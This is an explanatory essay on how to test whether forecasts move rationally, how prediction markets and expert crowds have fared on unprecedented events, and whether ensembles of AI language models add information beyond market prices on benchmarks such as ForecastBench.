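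Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0%, a movement (the sum of squared changes) of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

Suppose a forecast goes 0.30, 0.60, 0.25, 0.55, 0.35. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.1225, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to about 0.34. For a rational forecast that starts at 0.30, the squared changes should on average add up to no more than 0.21 before the question is settled. This forecast has already exceeded that, yet its uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23.

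### Why one path proves little

A rational forecast can also swing back and forth. Augenblick and Rabin imagine two politicians who take turns risking a blunder that would lose the election. If the risk is 25% each turn and the election is far away, the correct forecast of either politician's chance of winning alternates between 43% and 57% until one of them blunders.

Movement can't be negative, so its average limits how often it can be large. If the average is 0.21, movement can reach 0.34 in at most 61% of cases, which is no reason to doubt the forecast above. Under Augenblick and Rabin's tighter but still cautious bound, a single path that starts at 0.30 needs a movement of about 2.5 to be rejected at the 5% level. That is roughly 29 swings of the size in the example. A single path can never be rejected for moving too little, because a forecast that rises slowly may have faced a small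 risk of collapse at every step.

Luck averages out over many questions. Suppose 100 settled questions all started at 30% and their average movement was 0.34, which is 0.13 more than the 0.21 expected from a rational forecast. By Augenblick and Rabin's bound, the standard deviation of a rational forecast's movement is at most 0.52 per question. If the questions are independent, the average has a standard error of at most 0.052, so the excess is at least 2.5 standard errors. For their main test, which averages the gap between movement and the fall in uncertainty over all changes, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across the data.

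### Volunteers, an algorithm and a betting exchange

In a 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three data sets. Rational forecasts should give a ratio of 1.

| Source | Probabilities | Events | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting geopolitics, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a website whose algorithm forecasts baseball games in progress | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
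| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair during sports events | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. This seems to be a lasting trait, since volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half. The Betfair ratio fell to 1.01 when very small trades were excluded, which suggests that most of the excess movement on Betfair came from the mechanics of trading.

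Noise is an obvious explanation for the volunteers' excess movement. Random errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the expected movement at every update. If someone's real view stays at 50% but each report is off by about five points, 50 updates add 0.25, which is as much as a rational forecast should move in total from 50% to the final answer. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points near 50% to explain the whole excess, which they thought was too large for reporting mistakes. But Satopää and colleagues found a lot of noise in the same series of tournaments, and people's real views can also fluctuate at random.

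Analysts can check for short-lived noise by adding up a forecast's squared daily changes and comparing the total with the same sum for monthly changes. The two totals should be equal on average for a rational forecast, but noise makes the daily total larger. Averaging removes most independent noise, so a large crowd's mean should show less of this excess than its members' forecasts. If the mean still moves too much, the members are probably overreacting together.

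In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence in experiments, betting markets and financial markets. Most news about a distant event is weak evidence, so forecasts of such events are more likely to move too much than too little.

### Does one revision predict the next?

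An older test looks for slow reactions. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, pointed out that forecasters know their own past revisions, so those revisions shouldn't help to predict the next one. The test is a regression:

this revision = a + b × previous revision + error

If b is zero, the forecast passes. A positive b means revisions tend to continue in the same direction, a sign of slow reaction to news. A negative b means they tend to reverse, as they do with noise or overreaction. In forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, Nordhaus found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had studied about 1,200 revisions by major forecasters and concluded that they absorbed news slowly, a pattern that fits forecasters disliking to look inconsistent.

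Forecasts that respond slowly to news also move too little. Suppose news justifies going from 50% to 90%, but a forecaster raises the forecast by ten points a month for four months. The movement is 0.04, while uncertainty falls by 0.16. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of forecasters who gave each signal too little weight, their test detected the error in 63% of samples of 100 questions, compared with 14% for a test based on consecutive changes. Augenblick and Rabin expect the consecutive-changes test to do better when people overreact and soon correct themselves.

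A positive b is harder to interpret when the forecast is an average. Suppose five forecasters start at 50% and get separate signals, each right 70% of the time. Three signals point to "yes" and two to "no", so the mean is 54%. If the forecasters then gradually learn each other's signals, the mean will climb to 70%. Its earlier revisions will predict later ones even though nobody reacted slowly to what they had seen. An analyst can check whether each forecaster's past revisions also predict their later ones. If only the average's revisions are predictable, the forecasters probably hold private information that the average doesn't yet reflect.

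The same reasoning applies to the political prices that Le found too close to 50%. If they are, they should on average move away from 50% before the event, though this could result as easily from traders' caution as from information spreading slowly.

Solimano's *Are prediction markets really the future of forecasting?* reports Clinton and Huang's finding that 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets in the 2024 American election had negative serial correlation, meaning that a rise one day tended to precede a fall the next. This is a sign of overreaction, but a weaker one than it sounds, because about half of all markets would show some negative correlation by chance. Trades that alternate between a market maker's buying and selling prices also produce it.

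### A forecast that never moves

A forecaster who gives every question its base rate passes both tests. If the base rate is 30%, the forecast stays there until the answer arrives, then jumps by 0.7 in 30% of cases and by 0.3 in the other 70%. The squared jump averages 0.21. Ignoring some of the evidence doesn't make a forecaster fail either, because the forecasts look like those of a rational person who never saw that evidence.

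A moving forecast can also pass the test without containing information. A computer could generate a drift-free path at random, and nobody could tell from the path alone that it had nothing to do with the event. The formula also can't detect drift at 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero. If a crowd always went from 50% to 75%, whatever the news, its movement at that step would still equal its fall in uncertainty.

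Researchers therefore also need to check the changes against outcomes. They can regress outcomes on an early forecast and its later change. The coefficient on the change should be about 1 if the change was justified and 0 if it was noise. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, did this for 1,421 basketball games on Kalshi, using the price a day before each game and the change up to the start. The coefficient was 1.29, with a standard error of 0.22, so the changes carried real information, though not much, since the Brier score improved only from 0.204 to 0.199.

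### Did the price move before, with or after the news?

As with trades, forecast changes that come before public news and prove right suggest that forecasters have private information. Changes that come with the news suggest only that forecasters are paying attention, and changes that continue long afterwards show that they are slow to react.

During the games, Angelini and De Angelis compared each minute's price change with the change in a statistical model's estimate of the team's chances, based on the score and the time left. Prices moved about 0.64 points for every point the model's estimate moved. If a price moved ten points less than the estimate, it moved another 2.4 points in the same direction as the estimate over the next fifteen minutes. But the model was no more accurate than the live price, with a Brier score of 0.164 for both, so some of the gap may be error in the model. Trading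 costs also exceeded the gains from trading on the delay.

Live sport produces news every few seconds, but news on most forecasting questions arrives less often. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compared average Polymarket prices in the 24 hours before and after news events related to each question, and measured how far they moved in bits. A move from 50% to 70% is 0.12 bits. If prices are rational, the average movement over many events equals the average fall in uncertainty on the logarithmic scale. A similar equality holds for squared changes.

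In one test, language models were asked to name developments that would move the price of each of 293 questions. Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline that chose moments at random. Either the models chose poorly, or prices move about as much when nothing identifiable has happened.

Some movement comes from a burst of orders in one direction. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, counted 44,976 moves of at least five points in 2024 and 2025 that came with concentrated one-sided trading. Either an informed trader or a reckless one can cause such a move. Journalists quoted the market's odds about 33% more often in the days afterward, though news that moved the price may also have prompted the articles. Forecasters who treat the quoted price as fresh evidence could then count one trader's opinion several times.

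After a price moves, it tends to return to its earlier level if the move was noise and to stay near its new level if the move reflected real information, so its later path gives some indication of who was trading. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket's jump after the 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump largely reversed, while the change after the attempt to assassinate Trump lasted. Later news can also reverse a justified change, so a single reversal is weak evidence of noise.

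Scoring a forecast every day can reward noise. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* that an average daily Brier score favors models with predictable reversals if the swings happen to go towards the eventual outcome. Suppose the evidence justifies 60% throughout, but one model spends a week at 80% before returning to 60%. If the event happens, that model scores 0.04 each day that week, a lower and therefore better score than the steady forecast's 0.16.

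### Median dates and fixed dates

People often forecast distant events by giving a median date, the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. This date can move even when the forecasts are correct. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a crowd's median date for an event is the start of 2033, and that the event has the same chance of happening each year until it does. That chance must be about 9.4%. If the event doesn't happen in 2026, the median date is still seven years away, so the crowd should move it to the start of 2034. There is a 61% chance that the event won't happen in the first five years, in which case the crowd's date should be the start of 2038. A critic could accuse the crowd of endlessly postponing its prediction, a common complaint about forecasts of advanced AI, even though every forecast was right.

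If the event happens, the date jumps back to the present, but these jumps are too rare and too small to cancel the drift. On average, the median in this example moves about 0.3 years later each year. The mean date would not drift, but it is infinite if the event might never happen. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that any sequence of expected values could be rational if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. So there is no limit on how much a mean date may rationally move unless the forecasters also report how uncertain they are.

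Median dates can also exaggerate small changes of opinion. If a crowd gives an event a 49% chance of happening by 2040 and a 51% chance by 2060, raising both figures by two points moves the median from between those years to before 2040.

A better measure to follow is the probability that the event happens by a fixed date. In the example, the chance of the event by the start of 2033 begins at 50%, falls to 45% after one quiet year and reaches 18% after five. The possible jump to 100% if the event happens exactly offsets these falls, so the probability doesn't drift on average. The date has to stay the same, because a yearly survey about "the next ten years" covers a different period each time. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends Nordhaus's idea from single numbers to full distributions, so if forecasters give a probability for every possible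 date, researchers can test the whole set.

### Testing a forecast before the outcome

Researchers can run these tests on questions that won't be resolved for decades. Suppose a platform tracks 300 questions about 2050 for three years. Average uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.20, while average movement is 0.04, four times what the fall in uncertainty justifies. Total movement is 12, well above the recommended minimum of 3. But one news story can move dozens of related questions, so the evidence is weaker than 300 independent questions would provide.

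Some evidence suggests that forecasts are less accurate when their changes can be predicted in advance. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' starting opinions predicted how those opinions would change, including on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They often did, and where the answers were known, more predictable changes went with worse Brier scores.

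Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them, because they rarely detect a wrong starting assumption. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who interpreted every signal correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 questions, the test flagged them 6% of the time, barely more often than it flags forecasters who make no mistakes. A crowd that starts with a shared mistake about the distant future, and gets little evidence to correct it, could pass every year until the outcome.

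## How have crowds done on events without precedent?

Forecasters are most likely to share a wrong starting assumption when the past offers little guidance. For example, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the base rate for the years since then is zero, but very different levels of risk are consistent with that record. If the risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had a 7% chance of getting from 1945 to 1997 without a nuclear war. If it had been 1% a year, the chance would have been 59%. Over the next 25 years, a 5% annual risk means a 72% chance of nuclear war, and a 1% annual risk means a 22% chance.

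In other cases, similar events have happened, but people disagree about which ones count as similar. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, used a 1988 list of 21 possible new nuclear powers. Three of them (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, a base rate of 14%. Across all the world's roughly 200 countries, the rate would be 1.5%.

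Other events have little precedent. Before Britain voted on leaving the European Union in 2016, it had held only two nationwide referendums. Auld and Linton (2017), in *The behaviour of betting and currency markets*, point out that one was held 41 years earlier and the other was about a different subject.

### Accuracy and recall

In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before contracts resolved, counting a price as accurate if it was on the correct side of 50 cents. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) explain in *Whether Is Not When* why this figure reveals little about how well the crowd foresaw the events that did happen. About 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no contracts have resolved "no", so someone who gave every event a 1% chance would be about 74% accurate by this measure without foreseeing anything. Fan and colleagues prefer recall, which is how often the crowd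 had given at least a 50% chance to the events that happened.

A week before the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket had 25 contracts on whether the United States would strike by a given date. Seven had deadlines before the strike, and all seven were correctly trading below 50 cents. The other 18 would resolve "yes", but only eight were above 50 cents. Accuracy was therefore 60%, but recall was 44%.

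A forecaster who gives every event 100% gets perfect recall, so analysts also need precision, the share of warnings that turn out to be right.

### Reading several deadlines as one forecast

A strike by 28 February is also a strike by 31 December, so the contract with the later deadline should never be cheaper. Fan and colleagues call a set of such contracts a deadline ladder. A week before the strike, the contracts for 28 February, 31 March and 31 December cost 20, 63 and 75 cents. Subtracting each price from the next gives a forecast of the date.

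| Period | Chance of a first strike in this period | Chance if there is a strike by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| By 28 February | 20% | 27% |
| March | 43% | 57% |
| April to December | 12% | 16% |
| No strike by 31 December | 25% | – |

Anyone who saw only the February contract would have concluded that traders thought a strike unlikely. They thought it likely, but probably later.

The log score of this forecast is the sum of a score for whether the strike would happen and a score for when. Traders had put the chance of a strike at 75%, and the chance that it would come in the first period, if it happened, at 27%. The strike did come in the first period, an outcome to which they had therefore given 20%. In base 2, the logarithm of 0.20 is −2.32, of which −0.42 is for whether and −1.91 is for when.

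Fan and colleagues compare the second part with a reference forecast that has the same 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year but assumes the same risk each day. That reference gives only about a 3% chance of a strike by 28 February. On that day, traders had given the correct period about six times as much probability, a gain of roughly 2.6 bits.

But their timing was wrong both before and soon after that. On 14 January the contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents, but it paid nothing. The February contract fell from about 60 cents on 30 January to 7 cents the day before the strike. By then only three of the 19 contracts that were about to resolve "yes" were above 50 cents, a recall of 16%, down from 44% earlier.

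### 208 conflicts and 51 interest-rate decisions

Fan and colleagues started with 3,686 Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts and identified 208 unscheduled events that had happened. An AI agent searched the web for the first report of each event. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, which announce their meeting dates in advance.

One day before the first report, the main contract was at 50 cents or more for 109 of the 193 conflict events then trading (56%) and for all 51 rate decisions. A week before, the shares were 43% and 98%. The share for conflict events rose to 64% six hours before the report and 78% one minute before, though some of that late rise may come from earlier reports that the agent missed.

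Traders were much better at foreseeing diplomacy than military strikes or ceasefires. A day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and other diplomatic measures, and 32 cents each for strikes and ceasefires. Governments usually arrange talks with the other side and often announce them, but they have good reason to hide plans for an air strike. According to work that Fan and colleagues cite, the start of a war is hard to predict because states have private information and reasons to bluff. Contracts with more trading did not give earlier warnings.

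Fan and colleagues then scored 282 ladders on every day they could, giving 12,573 daily forecasts. On average, prices held 0.25 bits of information about whether an event would happen, compared with the base rate for ladders of similar length. This is about what a calibrated forecast of just under 80% gains over one of 50%. Prices held only 0.04 bits about when it would happen.

The timing figure is low partly because an event that never happens has no date to score, so all its forecast days count as zero. But even when the event did happen, the gain was only 0.11 bits. Nearly all of it came on days when traders already thought the event at least 50% likely. When they thought it less than 20% likely, their prices predicted the date less well than assuming a constant daily risk. For 50 of the events, Fan and colleagues took the prices from one day before the event and looked for the first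 deadline priced at 50 cents or more. Eight events had no such deadline, and for the other 42 it was typically 18 days too late.

Traders still bet heavily on dates. Fan and colleagues estimated that between 1.4% and 3.8% of the accounts that often bet on dates had real skill. But adding recent orders from skilled, new or very large accounts to the current price did not improve forecasts of whether an event would happen within three days. This daily test could miss orders placed in the last hour, such as those suspected insiders placed before the strike on Iran.

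### Can prices warn of an event within a week?

The first contract with a deadline at least seven days away overstates the chance of the event within seven days, because it also pays if the event happens later but before the deadline. Fan and colleagues instead estimate the seven-day chance from the whole ladder, assuming that the daily risk is constant between deadlines. In the Iran example, the chance of no strike falls from 80% at the end of February to 37% at the end of March, which implies a daily risk of about 2.5%. The chance of a strike by 7 March is therefore 33%.

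The table treats a probability of 50% or more as a warning. An event followed within seven days on 3.9% of the days.

| Forecast | Recall | Precision | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the single contract | 43.5% | 24.1% | 0.062 |
| Whole ladder | 18.8% | 44.5% | 0.033 |
| Always 3.9% | 0% | – | 0.038 |

As a seven-day forecast, the single contract's price did worse than the base rate. The ladder did only about 13% better than the base rate, although the base rate has an unfair advantage because it was calculated with hindsight.

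The number of trades makes these estimates look more certain than they are. The ladders come from only 45 separate storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran, and the timing gain is within the margin of error of zero. The results cover only one platform and one kind of event. Many of the events had some precedent, since the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

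The study was also limited to events that somebody had thought to list. For 76 of the 208 events, the main contract opened less than a week beforehand. Recall would probably be lower if the sample included events that nobody had imagined.

### Brexit and other surprises

On the day of the Brexit referendum, prices on the betting exchange Betfair implied a chance of a Remain vote as high as 94%, according to SBC News' *Brexit breaks betting records but bettors left shocked* (2016). *Brexit Shows Betting Markets Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Slade, 2016) reports that the chance was still 88% shortly before voting ended. Leave won by 52% to 48%. Bettors had traded a record £127 million on the exchange's referendum market.

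Other forecasters were less confident. Good Judgment, which grew out of the forecasting tournament described earlier, gave Leave a 25% chance, and a prediction market called Almanis gave it 19%. Auld and Linton found that spread-betting trades between the close of voting and the first result implied chances from 10.7% to 37.5%, averaging 25%. A market estimate of Leave's chances could therefore be 6% or 37.5%, depending on which market someone checked and when.

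The polls provide a reference forecast. A YouGov poll published just after voting ended had Leave at 48.4%. In the previous six general elections, final polls had typically missed the Conservative share by 2.7 percentage points. If errors in referendum polls were the same size and followed a bell curve, Leave had a 27% chance of winning. Auld and Linton thought that a vote with so little precedent called for assuming a typical error of 5 points, which raises the chance to 37%. A forecast of 25% was therefore close to what anyone could have worked out from the polls, and Betfair bettors were much more confident than the polls justified.

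Its odds may also have influenced other markets. A commentator quoted by International Adviser (2016) thought Leave was more likely than the bookmakers' odds implied, but said the odds had made it easier for investors to believe in a Remain vote. If so, the currency market agreed with the bookmakers partly because investors were following the odds. People had some reason to trust them. According to the Lincoln Daily News, bookmakers had done better than pollsters on the 2014 Scottish independence referendum and the previous general election.

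Forecasts of the American presidential election that November also varied widely. FiveThirtyEight's model gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance, the *New York Times* model 15%, and PredictWise, which relied mainly on betting markets, 11%. Trump's victory is only weak evidence that FiveThirtyEight was a better forecaster than PredictWise, favouring it by 2.6 to 1.

On 20 February 2020, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world would have 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases a month later, but it had more. Such a miss is stronger evidence of a mistake than one at 25%, although a forecaster who answers hundreds of questions should expect a few misses at 3%.

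Lists of surprises like these can make any forecaster look bad. If a calibrated crowd gives 100 separate events a 20% chance each, about 20 will happen, and people will remember those. If only forecasts above 50% count as predicting an event, the crowd's recall on those 100 events would be zero, even though its probabilities were accurate.

Judging forecasters only on the extreme events that happened also rewards exaggeration, so people who always predict disaster look wise after one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a quantity with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster always gave the best possible forecast, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the other forecaster. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower,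 at 1.61 against 2.12.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability given, as calibration checks do, rather than by what happened. Grouped that way, the million forecasts described earlier overestimated the chance of military conflict, so the low prices before strikes do not show that traders generally underrate the risk of war. Raising every such price would improve recall but probably make the forecasts worse.

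### Social scientists in the first year of the pandemic

A forecaster can also face a familiar quantity in unfamiliar conditions. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a tournament led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann that began in May 2020. In it, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party and racial bias. The teams forecast each month of the following year. In November 2020, 120 teams used the newer data to forecast the next six months.

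The organisers compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple methods: the historical average, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those in the past. The scientists did significantly better than all three methods on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. In the second tournament, they did significantly worse than the straight-line trend on polarisation. The organisers also asked 802 members of the public for forecasts in the first tournament, and the scientists beat them on four measures.

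Many teams seem to have started from the last few data points and expected little change. Several measures moved unusually in the first months of the pandemic and then returned towards normal, so forecasts were worse for the first six months than for the second. New data improved forecasts more than a shorter forecast horizon did. Teams that entered both tournaments had an average error 22% lower for the same six months when they had seen how the pandemic began.

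Teams that used past data did better than those that relied only on theory or intuition, and simpler models did better than complex ones. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. But these comparisons average the errors of separate teams, so an average of the teams' forecasts might have done better.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that old long-range forecasts are hard to score because many were too vague or nobody can now get the data to check them. Tetlock and colleagues avoided these problems by returning to precise forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, had collected in 1988 and 1997. (He is not the Tetlock who studied TradeSports.) The team chose changes that are slow and uncommon but not too rare, to give forecasters a fair chance.

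In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same, and also forecast whether secession or a dispute would change particular borders. Forecasters counted as experts if they had written about the subject or if it was a large part of their career. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero.

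The table compares their Brier scores with those of two simple forecasts. One was always "no change", and the other used the actual rate of change for each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
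| Base rate, with hindsight | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Nuclear experts clearly beat both simple forecasts at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up, found that this advantage held at every probability threshold a reader might choose for a warning.

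Experts did no better than non-experts at forecasting border changes. Both groups beat the base rate, but only slightly at 25 years. Experts gave an average 37% chance of change to the borders that did change in that time, including Ukraine's border with Russia, and 14% to those that did not. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the principles of the engineering needed for a bomb are better understood than those of border politics.

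The evidence for expertise in forecasting nuclear proliferation is weaker than it looks, because only three countries openly became nuclear powers, and two of them, India and Pakistan, did so within weeks of each other. Tetlock and colleagues' significance tests also overstate the amount of data by counting each country's 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts as separate cases.

Tetlock and colleagues also found that averaging enough forecasts beat both the typical individual and the base rate at every horizon. A more elaborate method, designed to combine forecasters' separate evidence, did best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average did slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters had different information about the nearer future, while their disagreements about the distant future were mostly noise. If so, even a long-range average that beats the base rate may contain little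 private information.

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts on proliferation gave an average of 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the experts had better scores. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. A single outcome therefore decided which group seemed to know more. The same problem affects the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of catastrophes by 2100. Both 1997 groups put the chance of nuclear use at about 30% over 50 years and 40% over 100. If the world stays free of nuclear war, nobody can give those forecasts a final score until 2047 and 2097.

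## Do groups of AI models add information to a forecast?

Forecasters can put the same question to several language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and average their answers. Researchers call such a group of models an ensemble. A 2024 study found that the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as that of 925 people. Philip Tetlock, a co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton that the people were educated adults but not elite forecasters. Models have improved a great deal since the study.

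AI models in a group share much of their information. Companies train them on much the same public text, forecasting systems often give every model the same news search results, and some benchmarks put the market price in the prompt. The models rarely have private information, because almost everything they have read is public. They can still improve on a market price if traders have missed or misread some of the public evidence. But a model that repeats the price is exactly as accurate as the market and adds no information, so matching a crowd's accuracy and adding information to its forecast need separate tests.

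### How much do models' errors overlap?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without letting them search the news. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that above 1.3.

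This correlation does not by itself show that the models make the same mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two people independently choose 40% or 60% at random for events that happen half the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The effective number still correctly indicates how little averaging the forecasts would improve the Brier score, because averaging cannot remove the randomness in the events themselves.

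Other figures are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.08 on the same questions, which means much of their error was avoidable. Some of it probably came from news that was unavailable to all three.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem with outcomes because two models can be wrong in different ways. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so, as in the Philadelphia and Harrisburg example, the majority sometimes outvoted models that had the right answer.

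Models from different companies make less correlated errors than repeated answers from one model. On reasoning problems, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.68 for repeated answers and 0.47 for models from different families. At those correlations, five repeated answers would count as about 1.3 independent ones, and five answers from different families as about 1.7. But more accurate models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agreed more often when both were wrong.

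### Which models are worth combining?

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic ran five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems. They scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from an open model that Mantic had trained on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

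On Metaculus' Baseline score, which has a maximum of 100, the best team without Grok 4 scored 1.7 points lower than the best team with it, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar.

Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so luck may explain part of its lead. They also ran the news searches in advance and put the results into fixed prompts. If all the models received the same articles, Grok 4 contributed either a different interpretation of them or information from its training, and the gain may have come mostly from reducing noise.

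*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker models combined could beat a stronger one. The study sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 comparison groups, some of which overlapped, and learned the weights for each pair on questions not used in the test. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models beat the strongest model. The average group had about 70 such pairs, so a few of those wins could be luck. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

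Ensembles can also forecast worse than their best member. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models ranked business ventures before anyone knew how the ventures would do. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results. An ensemble of all 20 models did worse, as did a team of the top three. Only a pair of strong models did better, at 0.77, and that difference was not significant.

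### The copier line

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main public benchmark of AI forecasting. Each round has 500 questions. Half are about data series from databases, such as share prices or temperatures, and half come from Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For these market questions, the prompt includes the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before forecasts are due.

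In August 2026 the pseudonymous analyst Dominus used the benchmark's public files to examine what the models had added to the market price (*The Copier Line*). Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than that price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The leaderboard converts Brier scores to an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, after adjusting for question difficulty. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The copier line is the index of someone who submits the displayed price unchanged. On 11 August that price had an estimated Brier score of 0.0845, so the copier line was 70.9.

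| Market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, price hidden | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Submitting the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Submitting the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median, from July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, from the company Cassi | 76.6 |

The second and third rows come from a paired experiment in which ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on identical questions, once with the price and once without. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. Yet models given the price still scored below the price itself, so on average their changes to it made the forecast worse. These baseline models lack the search tools that outside teams can use, which makes their poor scores without a price less surprising.

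The count of 442 overstates how many entries did worse than the price they were shown. Dominus's test uses the benchmark's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date, ten days newer than the price in the prompt. The newer price has a Brier score 0.0076 lower, so an entry that copied the displayed price should do slightly worse than it, and with enough questions the difference could count as significant. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the line for copying the displayed price, though that count includes no test for luck.

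Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both beat even the newer price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before any correction. Among 527 entries, chance alone could produce about two results like these. Dominus argues that these two should be judged separately because other people had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human comparison, but less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled out its system for ranking first on largely the same questions.

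Some of Dominus's figures can be checked. The p-values Dominus quotes from the institute match those in the institute's own post, and the scoring formula reproduces the superforecasters' published index of 75.6. The count of 442 is Dominus's own calculation, but a second analysis of the same benchmark supports the same general conclusion.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, which also builds forecasting systems, applies a form of encompassing test to 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds. One regression predicts the outcomes from the market price alone, and another uses both the price and a model's forecast. After a correction for the better fit that any extra variable produces, the models added an average of about 0.0014 bits of information per question, with no increase between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters added about 0.13 bits,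 but that figure is based on only one round and 56 questions.

Vaticinus Research also shows why a leaderboard can't identify which entries add information to the market price. If everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each entry's score leaves the ranking unchanged. An entry that copies an accurate market price still ranks above a noisier forecast that contains new information.

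### Have AI systems matched superforecasters?

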